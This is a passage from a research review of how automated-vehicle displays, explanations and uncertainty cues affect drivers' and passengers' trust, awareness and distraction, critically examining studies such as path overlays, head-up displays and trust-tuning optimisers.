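All three indirect effects are statistically significant and none of the direct effects are. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays increased successful takeovers mainly by making drivers more aware.

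For the path display, the direct effect cancels out the indirect one, so the model provides no evidence that drivers with a path took over more successfully overall than drivers with no overlay. The direct effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −1.00 to 0.31, so the experiment cannot rule out a real disadvantage.

A bigger problem is that drivers rated their awareness after they had either braked in time or failed to. Those who had just avoided a pedestrian had more reason to feel aware than those who had just hit one, so success could partly explain the awareness ratings, rather than the other way round. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. Asking drivers about the scene just before the hazard appeared would have avoided this.

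The two analyses also differ on which displays raised awareness. In the ordinary comparison, only boxes did, while in the path analysis of takeover success, all three displays did. In a second path analysis, of how early drivers took over, only boxes had a clear indirect effect, of about 0.17 seconds. Boxes therefore have the most consistent support, although the only sign they gave of a missed hazard was a missing box.

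Wang and colleagues' claim that drivers were more vigilant at night is not reliable. They write in their discussion that awareness was higher at night, but in their results it was 0.25 points lower (p = 0.03).

### Higher trust in a car that has just failed

Wang and colleagues conclude that showing a car's intentions is better for building trust, while showing what it has detected is better for building awareness. Their data support the claim about trust only if any increase in trust counts as a success, because the drivers gave their ratings just after the car had tried to drive into something. In the example of level and gap, these ratings belong in the "car wrong" column, where calibrated trust should be low.

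The higher ratings also have more favourable explanations. A driver who saw the green line run through a pedestrian may have felt able to rely on the display because it revealed the mistake in time. The ratings may also reflect the trouble-free driving before each event, when the line matched what the car did. According to Colley and colleagues, a 2020 study by Johannes Kraus and colleagues found that a highly transparent system can prevent a loss of trust after a malfunction. But steady trust is desirable only if the malfunction is weak evidence of how the car will behave next time. In this simulator, each failure was followed by another until the loop ended.

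Trust was 7.6 points lower at night and 8.2 points higher after visible hazards. The car failed in every event, so these differences are more closely related to the drivers' success in taking over than to the car's reliability.

The study also did not compare the number of unnecessary takeovers between displays. If a driver took over when nothing was wrong, the researchers classed it as an error and resumed the drive. A driver who braked at every junction would have had a perfect record of successful takeovers.

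### Photographs of safe and dangerous paths

The Australian photo experiment with 394 drivers, published in 2023, measured trust in safe and dangerous versions of each scene. Participants looked at photographs of traffic with the car's path drawn on the road. The path was green if the car would speed up or keep its speed, yellow if it would cruise and red if it would brake. In the dangerous versions, the path showed that the car was about to hit something. Participants decided whether a human needed to intervene.

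Participants were right 87% of the time. Their trust averaged 5.46 out of 7 when the path was safe and 2.24 when it was dangerous. A designer would hope for this pattern, which is the opposite of what the higher ratings in Guangzhou suggest.

However, the task was much easier than supervising a car. The researchers had explained the colours and shown participants a safe and a dangerous example. Participants then did two practice trials and had to correct any mistakes before moving on. The article reports 3,151 answers, almost exactly eight per person, although there were only six test photographs. The 87% may therefore include the two practice trials.

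Every photograph had a path, so the experiment cannot show how much the path improved people's decisions. Adding photographs without a path would not have helped, because the safe and dangerous versions of a scene differed only in the path. A useful comparison needs a moving car, in which drivers without a path display can still feel whether the car is slowing down.

Participants took 4.75 seconds on average to answer when the path was dangerous, including the time to move the cursor and click. They were faster than when the path was safe (5.96 seconds) but made more mistakes. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 66 metres in 4.75 seconds. The path in Guangzhou covered only the next three to five seconds, so a driver who took as long as these participants could reach the hazard before deciding.

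Adding boxes around road users made no difference to accuracy, speed or trust. But the boxes were the same in the safe and dangerous versions, so they gave no information about the danger. This result doesn't show whether drivers would notice a missing box.

Failures were also much more frequent in both experiments than they would be in a real car. A dangerous path is easy to recognise in the sixth photograph of a short test, but a driver may not be looking when one appears after a month of correct paths. In a 2018 simulator study by Eric Greenlee and colleagues, 22 people watched for cars that had stopped dangerously at junctions while their own car drove itself. The share of hazards they detected fell by more than 30% over 40 minutes.

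### When only the message is wrong

A car can also drive well while its explanations are poor. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people in the US simulated rides of 10 to 30 seconds, with a message both spoken and shown on the dashboard. Each person watched three versions of each of nine scenes, with the same safe driving in all three.

| | Accurate message | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
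|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

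A wrong reason alone accounted for well over half of the total drop in comfort and confidence. This matters because a car can easily announce the right action with the wrong reason, whether it uses stock phrases or a language model.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving worse when only the words had changed. But if the same software produces the message and controls the driving, lower confidence is sensible even though the ride went well. A person who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian has reason to think that the car mixes up road users and may misjudge how they will move.

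An explanation is much weaker evidence of how well a car drives if the text has little connection with the path, as in some of the models that Manalu and colleagues tested. Passengers cannot tell whether an explanation came from such a model, so a bad one could make them distrust a competent car, and a fluent one could make them trust an incompetent car.

Kaufman and colleagues also compared two kinds of messages that named the wrong action: those that would have caused a crash if the car had acted on them, and those that would not. The potentially dangerous messages lowered confidence in the driving by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction by a further 0.46, but had no clear effect on whether people would rely on the car.

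A wrong reason reduced comfort less in scenes that people considered more harmful, and more in scenes that they considered more difficult. People were already uncomfortable relying on the car in harmful scenes, so their comfort may have had less room to fall.

These effects are probably larger than they would be in everyday use. Participants saw each scene with one correct message and two wrong ones, which made the mistakes easy to spot and may have revealed what the study was about. Kaufman and colleagues also cite research in which non-experts often overlooked errors in a system's explanations and assumed the system was right. A passenger who is reading and hears a wrong reason only once may not notice the error.

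### Specific messages that reveal poor detection

A designer could hide such mistakes by making the messages vaguer. If the car says "vehicle" whenever it detects a van, bus or motorbike, the message won't reveal when it has mistaken one for another. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested whether passengers feel safer with these vaguer messages.

In a virtual-reality simulator at the University of Oxford, 39 people each took three rides of about four to five minutes in a Level 4 car. On one ride, a voice gave only vague messages, such as "stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane" at a red light. On the other two, it named each object specifically, with one mistake in 22 messages on one ride and 12 in 24 on the other. The mistakes did not affect the driving. Passengers could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

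| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per minute | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Passengers felt no safer with vague messages than with specific messages that were almost always right. When half of the specific messages were wrong, passengers were more anxious than on either of the other rides. They also felt less safe than when the specific messages were almost always right (p = 0.017), but not significantly less safe than with vague messages after correction for multiple comparisons.

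The two rides with specific messages come close to a test of calibration because they represent a car with good detection and a car with poor detection. Passengers' feelings about the two rides differed accordingly. Vague messages would have hidden the difference, because they sound the same however badly the car identifies objects. One passenger said general words such as "road user" gave the impression that the car understood its surroundings better, which would be overtrust in a car with poor detection.

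Omeiza and colleagues measured safety, anxiety and the wish to take over, but not trust. Each ride also had its own route, so route differences may have influenced the ratings. The mistakes also varied in seriousness. Calling a car a van hardly matters to a passenger, but "moving because traffic light is switched off", said at a green light, suggests that the car may be unable to determine whether it has priority. The study does not show how much each kind of mistake contributed to the anxiety.

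More anxiety is a drawback for Level 4 passengers, because they can do nothing about the car's detection during the ride. Detailed messages help them later, when they decide whether to use the service again. A developer who removes the detail to calm passengers should at least keep it in the logs, where engineers can act on it.

### Voice agents that are right two times in three

Drivers who must respond to a message have a harder choice because they may have to act before they can check it. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) studied this with 30 drivers at Virginia Tech. A small humanoid robot on the dashboard asked them to take over from a Level 3 car in fog, at roadworks and in similar situations. Everything the robot told half the drivers was true, while one in three pieces of information it gave the others was false.

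All 30 drivers drove twice. On the first drive, the robot stated the action and the reason together. On the second, it stated only the action, and drivers could ask for more, though nine never did.

Drivers with the unreliable robot took 2.45 seconds to take over after the request ended, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others (p = 0.037). Taylor and colleagues think these drivers were checking the road before acting. This is what a driver should do with a doubtful message, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 25 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds.

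Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, so Taylor and colleagues emphasise compliance, the number of requests that drivers obeyed. When the robot gave only the action, drivers obeyed the unreliable robot less often than the reliable one (p = 0.035). When it also gave reasons, compliance did not clearly differ. The researchers infer that full explanations led drivers to trust an unreliable robot too much, and suggest that a system could say less when its information is uncertain.

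The evidence for this is thin, because drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests. The drive without automatic reasons always came second, so drivers of the unreliable car had already heard a full drive of false statements. That experience could explain the refusals as well as the missing reasons could. Refusing was also safe, since the simulated car avoided the obstacle by itself if the driver did nothing. A driver who discovered this had less reason to obey the next request.

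Many of the false statements may also have gone unnoticed. Drivers with the unreliable robot rated the system's accuracy at 4.87 out of 7, only 0.86 points below the reliable one. This contrasts with the sharp drops in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, where participants saw the correct and incorrect messages side by side with the same scene.

*The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance* (2023), a thesis, describes another pair of simulator experiments at Virginia Tech, with results closer to calibrated trust. In the first, 27 drivers generally preferred an agent that volunteered information to one that waited for questions, and they had higher awareness and lower workload when the agent was reliable. In the second, 53 drivers each received one of three amounts of information and used both a reliable and an unreliable agent. Drivers who received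 the middle amount reported more trust and awareness and less workload, but only when the agent was reliable.

The middle amount of information therefore raised trust only when the agent was reliable. Unlike in Taylor and colleagues' study, drivers took longer to take over with the reliable agent. A long takeover time could mean that drivers doubted the message in one experiment and felt no hurry in the other, so takeover time alone is a poor measure of trust.

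Taylor and colleagues describe research on target recognition in which a more transparent assistant led to the best performance when it was reliable and the worst when it was not. This suggests a risk in giving people more information, because people who understand how an assistant reached its answer may feel that they have checked the answer.

### A stop that the car can explain

When a driverless shuttle detects that it cannot continue safely, it makes a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping and requesting help from a remote operator. Passengers feel the stop but are not told the reason, even though the shuttle has the information needed to explain it.

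In *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles* (2024), Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl asked 49 people in Germany to imagine such a stop behind a car blocking the road. Participants looked at pictures of five screens in random order and rated how well they understood the shuttle and could predict its behaviour. Each screen added something to the one before it in the table.

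| Information on the screen | Understanding and predictability (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause of the stop | 2.78 |
| Adds "Obstacle detected" | 3.39 |
| Adds that the shuttle has asked technical assistance for help | 3.56 |
| Adds the expected delay | 3.86 |
| Adds the next steps in resolving the problem | 4.13 |

Naming the obstacle produced the largest improvement and was the only single step with a statistically significant effect. Participants did not rate the screen as less easy to use when it showed more information. They considered the expected delay and the arrival time more important when they imagined being late for an appointment.

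Brandt and colleagues did not measure trust. They point out that passengers with no driving task may not need to understand a shuttle to trust it, and may rely instead on experience or its developers' reputation. Participants also saw all five screens, so they could easily guess that the fuller ones were meant to be better.

Every message in this study was correct, so the results show how to explain a failure that the car has recognised, but not how people react to a wrong explanation. A useful next case would be a shuttle that stops for a plastic bag and announces "Obstacle detected", which is true but might make an unnecessary stop look justified.

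### Showing doubt

A car can show how certain it is, as an option between driving confidently and stopping completely. Researchers have proposed such displays to prevent overtrust, since they would tell people when to pay more attention. Two experiments from 2013 both found safety benefits, but they found opposite effects on trust.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol with human features that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Participants were busy with other tasks, and the automation was highly reliable on some drives and less reliable on others. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They also seemed more aware of the situation and knew more about how the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more.

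In the other experiment, Tove Helldin and colleagues used seven bars in the instrument cluster to show the car's certainty. Drivers who saw the bars took control faster when they needed to than drivers who didn't, but they trusted the automation less.

The designs of the displays may partly explain the difference. A symbol that appears only when the car is uncertain leaves the driver undisturbed the rest of the time, which may make the car seem dependable. Bars that are always visible constantly remind the driver that the car might be uncertain. The two results are also compatible if trust fell during uncertain moments in both experiments, which an overall rating would not show.

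Drivers with the bars could spend longer on other tasks than drivers without them, though they reported less trust. They may have distrusted the car but relied on the bars to judge when to look up. This works as long as the car can detect when it is having difficulty.

*Automation Transparency*, a 2019 simulator study, showed drivers several levels of uncertainty through a display that Omeiza and colleagues describe as a heartbeat animation. Drivers adjusted their behaviour to the level shown, and the study concludes that the display helped them calibrate their trust and become more aware of the situation.

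In Colley and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a path changed from blue to red as certainty fell. The experiments provide limited evidence about the effects of showing uncertainty. In the simulated ride, fading the line made the situation slightly harder to understand. In the longer ride, the car's own path always had the colours, so the rise in trust (from 3.41 to 3.71 out of 5) could have come from the line, the colours or both. One participant wrote that the colours raised doubts about whether the car could drive.

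The colours in the simulated ride also gave viewers no way to tell when to be more careful than usual. The line was always blue near the car and red at its far end, because predictions become less certain further ahead. It would therefore look much the same before an easy bend as before a junction that the software could not handle.

Colley and colleagues themselves say that testing calibration would require measuring the car's capability and comparing cars that differ in capability. Jansen and colleagues did not compare a good detector with a bad one in their 2025 experiment either.

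Even a display that passed such a test would miss some silent failures, because software can assign high confidence to a wrong result. A car that has not detected a pedestrian has no uncertain detection to colour red. But it can still work out which parts of the road are hidden from its sensors, such as the space behind a parked car. Marking that space as unknown would have warned the drivers in Guangzhou about some of the hidden hazards, which were the ones where they most often failed to take over.

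## Workload, distraction and annoyance, and attempts to adapt the cues

Anything drawn on a windshield, including a mark for a hidden area, blocks some of the driver's view of the road and gives the driver one more thing to look at. An announcement can interrupt a conversation or a film. For a driver who must be ready to intervene, the most serious risk is noticing a hazard late or not at all. A passenger without controls can watch the screen for the whole ride without reducing safety, so the drawbacks for passengers are mainly effort and annoyance.

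### What drivers miss while reading a head-up display

Russell, Radlbeck and colleagues (2023), in *Head-Up Displays and Distraction Potential*, tested 48 drivers for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The head-up display showed ordinary information such as speed and direction, and participants drove manually. When an experimenter asked for their speed or direction on public roads, they looked at the head-up display for less time than at the dashboard or a mounted phone. But they were more likely to glance at the head-up display than at the other two when they were just driving.

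On a test track, the researchers gave drivers a harder reading task and had the vehicle ahead drop a cardboard box. Drivers reading the head-up display reacted no faster than those reading the dashboard or the phone, although the head-up display required them to look down only about 4 degrees, compared with 29 for the dashboard. Each driver could be surprised only once and the box was hard to see, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

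In a later experiment on the same track, De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025, *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS*) measured how much a head-up display makes drivers overlook. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere, even when looking straight at it. The 24 drivers followed another car at 35 mph and read text messages aloud from an augmented-reality head-up display. They also had to call out when they saw the lead car's third brake light come on, a child-sized mannequin beside the road, or an 18-centimetre grey square in the same position as the mannequin.

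Drivers missed 60 of 576 of these objects or responded too late, and 21 of the 24 drivers did so at least once.

| Text on the display | Odds of detecting an object without text, relative to this condition | 95% confidence interval | Average distance at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46 m |
| One line | 3.0 times higher | 1.1 to 8.8 | 38 m |
| Two lines | 4.5 times higher | 1.6 to 12.5 | 35 m |
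| Three lines | 5.4 times higher | 2.0 to 15.0 | 35 m |

Odds ratios can make an effect look larger than it is. If a driver detected 97% of objects without text, odds 5.4 times lower with three lines of text would reduce that to about 86%. The delay in noticing objects also matters, since a car at 35 mph travels 11 metres in about 0.7 seconds. However, the distances come from only 297 of the 516 objects that drivers detected in time.

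The differences between one, two and three lines were not significant, so the experiment gives better support for removing text than for shortening it.

Drivers noticed the child mannequin far more often than the brake light, although the light was straight ahead. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard suggest that people attend to objects more than to places, but viewing time may also explain the difference, since the light was on for only about two seconds while the mannequin stayed in view until the car passed it. Drivers also noticed the mannequin more often than the grey square, perhaps because a child is more important or because the mannequin was nearly seven times as tall.

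These results do not apply directly to path displays. Reading a message aloud takes more attention than seeing a line on the road. On the other hand, the drivers knew which objects to look for and had practised finding them, whereas a real hazard can be unexpected.

In an early NASA study that de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe, two of eight pilots never noticed an aircraft taxiing onto the runway. Later studies suggest that pilots miss fewer such events when the graphics outline something real, such as the runway, but more when the display draws a tunnel for them to fly through. A path display resembles the tunnel because it directs attention to the vehicle's own course, while a detection cue resembles the outline. In two recent driving studies, boxes around hazards made drivers less likely to overlook those hazards, but these results do not establish whether drivers become worse at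 noticing road users without boxes.

To find out, researchers would need to compare how well people detect an unmarked pedestrian when every other road user has a box and when there are no boxes. The car would have to be driving itself, because a driver who is steering has other reasons to watch the road.

### Graphics that cover a hazard or cannot reach it

Well-placed graphics can speed up drivers' reactions. *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces Across Driver Roles* (Vezzani, Strada and Bottino, 2026) covers 117 studies. In one of them, a head-up display cut the time to perceive a risk by 63% and reaction time by 35%. Other studies found that clutter and badly placed graphics led to more errors, and that graphics fixed to the screen slowed reactions to hazards.

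The shape of a detection cue also affects how well drivers understand it. In one study, drivers correctly interpreted a pedestrian's movement almost three times as often with a virtual shadow in front of the pedestrian's feet, pointing in the direction of travel, as with a box. A box can cover part of the person and the road behind them, and it does not show which way they are going. Colour can also make a cue hard to see, as when a red symbol appears against a red traffic light.

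According to Vezzani and colleagues, the field of view of current displays rarely exceeds 20 degrees, a limitation that many experiments hide by simulating graphics across the whole windshield. A display 20 degrees wide and centred on the road covers a width of about 7 metres at a distance of 20 metres. A pedestrian at that distance who is 5 metres to the side would be outside it, so the car could not draw a box around the person even if it had detected them. The driver would not know whether the box was missing because the car had missed the pedestrian or because the display was too narrow. In a sharp left turn, the most important part of the path would also lie outside the display.

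Of the reviewed studies that used only one test environment, 65 used virtual reality or a simulator, 19 used questionnaires, images or similar methods, and 8 took place on roads. Most of the evidence therefore comes from displays that lack the optical problems of real ones, such as glare and graphics misaligned with the road.

The best position for a graphic depends on the task. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Based Evaluation of Cognitive Style and Driving Task Effects*, found that graphics anchored to the road helped drivers look more efficiently during lane changes, while graphics fixed to the screen attracted attention better in pedestrian warnings. This is consistent with the slower reactions in the review, because a driver may notice a fixed symbol easily but still have to search the road for the pedestrian.

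Showing less information at once may help. In *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (2026), Chen, Li and Chen showed 21 drivers recordings of takeover requests in a Level 3 car. The drivers looked at the information sooner, and made fewer and shorter fixations, when it appeared in stages than when it appeared all at once. Shorter looks would leave more time for watching the road, but the drivers only watched recordings, so the experiment does not show whether they would have responded better in a real takeover.

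### Feeling less busy and seeing more

Most experiments on cues measure workload by asking people about it, which does not show whether anyone missed a hazard. Du and colleagues found no clear change in workload when a car explained its actions, while Avetisyan and colleagues found an increase with one of their three explanations. Neither result is good evidence about distraction, because a display can hold someone's attention without feeling like work.

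*Interaction Design of Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays*, a master's thesis by Allander and Hassan (2026) in collaboration with Volvo, measured workload and gaze. Twenty people from Volvo drove manually on public roads near Gothenburg, once with navigation arrows on an augmented-reality head-up display and once without. They could also see the route on the centre screen.

| Measure | Without head-up display | With head-up display |
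|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (0–100) | 28.9 | 17.7 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 41.5 | 19.5 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| Time looking at the centre screen | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| Time looking at the head-up display area | 42.4% | 45.8% |

Drivers spent about 2.5 seconds less per minute looking down at the centre screen, which reduced one kind of distraction. It is less clear what they looked at instead, because the road is visible through the head-up display and the eye tracker could not distinguish a glance at an arrow from a glance at the car beyond it. Drivers looked at that area 42% of the time even when the display was empty.

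The overall awareness score changed little because changes in its parts largely offset each other. The score is understanding plus available attention, minus the demands of the situation. With the display, drivers reported better understanding and lower demand, but their attention rating fell from 19.05 to 16.40. They may have needed less attention because the route was easier to follow, or they may have been less alert. A detection task would help separate these explanations, because less alert drivers should miss more targets.

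Workload can also rise without hurting performance. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who rely heavily on visual context to interpret what they see had larger pupils, which suggests greater effort, but performed about as well as the others. A driver who must work harder to keep up the same performance has less capacity left for something unexpected.

### Messages that arrive during another activity

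Messages can disturb whatever else passengers are doing. Hamid and colleagues found that their selective announcements were less disruptive than a message at every event, with no difference in average trust. In their results for the six events, delaying a message had different drawbacks from omitting it. Each pair of numbers gives the average rating with immediate messages, then with the selective version, on a scale from 1 to 7.

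| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective version | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | 20 seconds later | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 |
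| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | 20 seconds later | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

Passengers were almost bound to rate silence as less interruptive, because there was no message to interrupt them. The delayed messages provide a better test, since passengers heard the same recording in both versions. They found it less disruptive when it played 20 seconds later, and about as useful.

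The usual explanation is that a delayed message can wait for a natural break. This fits the arrival-time message, which came during a pause in the phone task, but not the message about the blocked drop-off point, because the video had no planned breaks. Passengers may have minded the interruption less once they had noticed for themselves that something had changed.

Silence worked best for the mild slowdown, where passengers rated it more appropriate than a message. For the pedestrian, they rated silence no more appropriate than a message and much less useful, even though they were watching the road and could see the person. One participant said that an immediate message "confirms that the car noticed the event too." A short acknowledgement could confirm this without a full explanation.

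The more a person trusted automated vehicles beforehand, the more the selective version raised their trust relative to constant messages (r = 0.72). Because average trust was nearly the same with both versions, people with low initial trust must have tended to trust the vehicle more with constant messages. A single setting would therefore suit some passengers better than others, and one participant asked for the option of a quieter mode.

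Giving fewer messages to people who trust the car is reasonable when they cannot control it. The same rule could be dangerous for Level 2 drivers, because those who most need reminders of the car's limits would hear the fewest.

The researchers also measured passengers' pupils while they watched the road. Pupils widened more when the car stayed silent about the pedestrian than when it spoke. Hamid and colleagues see this as evidence that passengers still responded to the event. Passengers may also have been working harder to tell whether the car had detected the pedestrian. If so, silence was less restful than the interruption ratings suggest.

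### Tuning 16 settings from one person's ratings

If the right amount of information varies with the scene and the person, one fixed display will often show too much or too little. *Effects of Driving Task Demands and Information Load on AR-HUD Cognitive Efficiency* (2026) describes total load as the combined complexity of the road and the display. In a 2021 experiment, *Little Road Driving HUD*, Rebecca Currano and colleagues found that a head-up display's effect on situation awareness depended on the complexity of the scene and the driver's behaviour. Colley, Jansen and colleagues take that result as a sign that displays need personalisation in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026).

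Their method comes from OptiCarVis, a system that Pascal Jansen, Mark Colley and other researchers presented in 2025. It adjusts 16 display parameters for an SAE Level 4 car. Seven show or hide elements such as detection cues, pedestrian predictions, the predicted paths of other vehicles or the car's own path. The other nine set the transparency or size of the elements. Three of the 16 parameters control the visibility, transparency and size of the car's own path.

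People cannot try every combination, so the system uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials:

1. The software chooses a value for each parameter, and the person watches a 33-second ride with the resulting display.
2. The person rates workload, trust, predictability, perceived safety, acceptance and visual appeal.
3. The software fits a statistical model to all the ratings so far. For settings that the person has not tried, the model gives a predicted rating and a measure of its uncertainty.
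4. The software chooses a new display that either has high predicted ratings or is uncertain enough to be worth testing.
5. The person watches the ride again, and the process repeats.

The software tries to improve several ratings at once, and these can conflict. If display A scores 4 for trust and 2 for ease, and display B scores 2 for trust and 4 for ease, neither is better on both. The software therefore keeps a set called the Pareto front, which contains every display that no other display matches or beats on all ratings.

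The software compares possible additions by measuring how much of the range of scores the set covers. With trust on one axis and ease on the other, the rectangles for A and B overlap and cover 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 12 squares. A display that scored 3 on both would add one square, and one that scored 4 for trust and 3 for ease would add two. If the model's predictions for both were equally certain, the software would try the second display first. With more than two ratings, the area becomes a volume in more dimensions, called the hypervolume.

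The search can start cold, from random displays, or warm, from a design by experts or by the person. In the three-day study, the expert warm start reached about 95% of its first-day improvement within about seven ratings. The cold start needed more ratings, but the warm starts did not produce better final displays.

### Three days of adjustments

Colley and colleagues tested this online with 74 people in the US. One group saw no graphics. The others used an average of eight experts' designs, a design of their own or one of three versions of the optimiser. On the first day, people using the cold-start version rated 15 short rides according to the article's procedure, or 20 according to its description of the settings. Everyone then watched an unfamiliar three-minute ride.

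After that day, the researchers randomly divided the participants who saw graphics into two groups. The first group kept the same display for two more days. For the second, the software made one more adjustment each day, based on the previous day's ratings. The table shows the second group's average ratings.

| Rating | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (1–20) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
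| Trust (1–5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Predictability (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Averaged over the three days, this group gave better ratings on all these measures than the group whose display stayed the same. But the average includes the first day, before the groups were treated differently, so a fairer test is whether the gap between them changed over time. It did for workload, perceived safety, usefulness, visual appeal and satisfaction. For trust, the corresponding F value gives a p of about 0.08, so the evidence that further adjustments raised trust is weak.

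The cold start produced more trust than the experts' average design (p = 0.006), but familiarity with the car's smooth driving could explain part of the difference. People with the experts' design had only the three-minute ride on the first day, while those with the cold start had already watched many short rides. An average of eight designs may also be a weak baseline. If some experts prefer a bold path and others a faint one, the average is a medium path that few of them would have chosen.

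The ratings still suggest that people liked influencing the display over several days. Final designs differed between people, which fits the idea that no single display is best, but the researchers consider this analysis preliminary because some records were incomplete. They also warn that changing a display after a driver has got used to it carries risks. A driver who expects a bright path could take a faint one as a sign of uncertainty.

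### A target that rewards overtrust

The optimiser is designed to maximise trust, and it stops early only if every rating is perfect. Its target does not account for whether the car is reliable enough to justify that trust. Colley and colleagues did not measure takeovers or actual situation awareness, so their study does not show that anyone overtrusted the car. However, the method would favour a misleading display if it got better ratings, which could lead to overtrust.

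In the earlier example of two cues, the optimiser would choose cue A because it produced higher average trust. If the optimiser instead maximised the gap between trust when the car is right and trust when it is wrong, it would choose cue B.

Some of the switches could make the problem worse. In the 2022 Ulm experiment, pedestrian predictions with mistakes lowered people's ratings of the car. An optimiser that received such ratings would learn to fade the predictions or turn them off, and the driver would lose a sign of the software's weakness. People would report less clutter, lower workload and more trust, and the optimiser would score all three as improvements.

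This may be acceptable for passengers in a reliable robotaxi, because they do not have to correct the car's mistakes. If the cues are for supervising drivers, the rides used for tuning would need to include errors, and the tuning target would need to score higher when drivers notice them. Designers could also prevent the software from hiding safety-related cues and let it adjust only their size or transparency within safe limits.

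### Adapting to the scene and to the driver

A display can also adapt during the ride without user ratings. In *VLM-driven Risk-Adaptive HUD Interactions for Trust Calibration in Automated Driving*, Ren, Zheng and Colley (2026) used a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to estimate the risk in a scene and set the OptiCarVis parameters. They compared a fixed display, a fixed display designed by a language model and two adaptive versions in an online study with 22 people.

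In the one-step version, the model chose the display settings directly from the scene. In the two-step version, it first labelled the risks and then chose settings to match. It might label a child between parked cars as a high risk, then make the detection cues more visible. People reported more trust and perceived safety, and lower workload, with two steps than with one. Ren and colleagues suggest that separating the steps makes the changes easier to interpret.

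That comparison is between two adaptive displays, so it doesn't show that adapting is better than a good fixed display. To test the calibration mentioned in its title, the study would also need scenes in which the model misjudged the risk. If a display becomes calm in safe scenes, people learn that calm means safe, which is dangerous if the model has failed to detect the child.

In *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (2020), Kumar Akash, Neera Jain and Teruhisa Misu used estimates of the driver's trust and workload to choose how much information the display gives. They modelled a driver in a city with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when the current state, here the driver's trust and workload, is uncertain. The system estimates that state from whether the driver relies on the automation and where they look, taking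 account of the car's reliability and the complexity of the scene.

As a simplified example, suppose the system initially estimates a 50% probability that the driver's trust is high. The driver then lets the car cross a junction, which 90% of drivers with high trust and 60% of drivers with low trust would do. The estimated probability of high trust rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. It could rise further if the driver also stops looking at the road.

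The system then needs a reward, a number that scores how good each outcome is. A simple version could give one point when the driver relies on the car in a situation it can handle or takes over in one it cannot, and subtract half a point when workload is high. The system would then add cues when they are likely to correct the driver's trust and remove them when the effort outweighs the benefit. Unlike the OptiCarVis target, this reward can increase when trust falls.

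The estimate is harder to make in a real car than in the example. A driver may keep their hands off the controls because they trust the car, because they are tired or because they have not noticed the junction. Akash and colleagues included gaze as well as reliance, which helps distinguish some of these cases. But a reward based on the car's ability requires the system to detect when the car cannot handle the situation. In a silent failure, the system does not detect the problem and may remove a cue just when the driver needs to look up.

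## Studies in moving vehicles

Videos and simulators do not expose people to real risk, and many also leave out the vehicle's motion. Four studies published between 2019 and 2025 tested cues on passengers in moving vehicles, but only one used a driverless car in public traffic.

### Who or what is driving

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human does what participants believe the automation does. *Context-Based Prototyping of Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Flohr, 2023) describes an example in which a curtain separated passengers in the back of a minivan from the driver. The researchers told the passengers that the vehicle drove itself and that the law required a safety driver. This method provides real traffic and motion without a working automated car. But participants are rating a careful human's driving, and because a human has no computed trajectory to display, researchers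 have to script a path or test another cue.

On a test track, a vehicle can follow a programmed route with nobody at the wheel, and researchers can stage events that would be too dangerous on a public road. But riders know that the track is closed, and one rider in the test-track study described below wrote that this was why they had not worried about crashing.

Commercial driverless taxis let researchers study real automation in traffic, with a working path display. However, researchers cannot deliberately make such a taxi fail, and they can do little to alter its display without the operator's cooperation, other than cover the screen.

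### A covered screen in a driverless taxi

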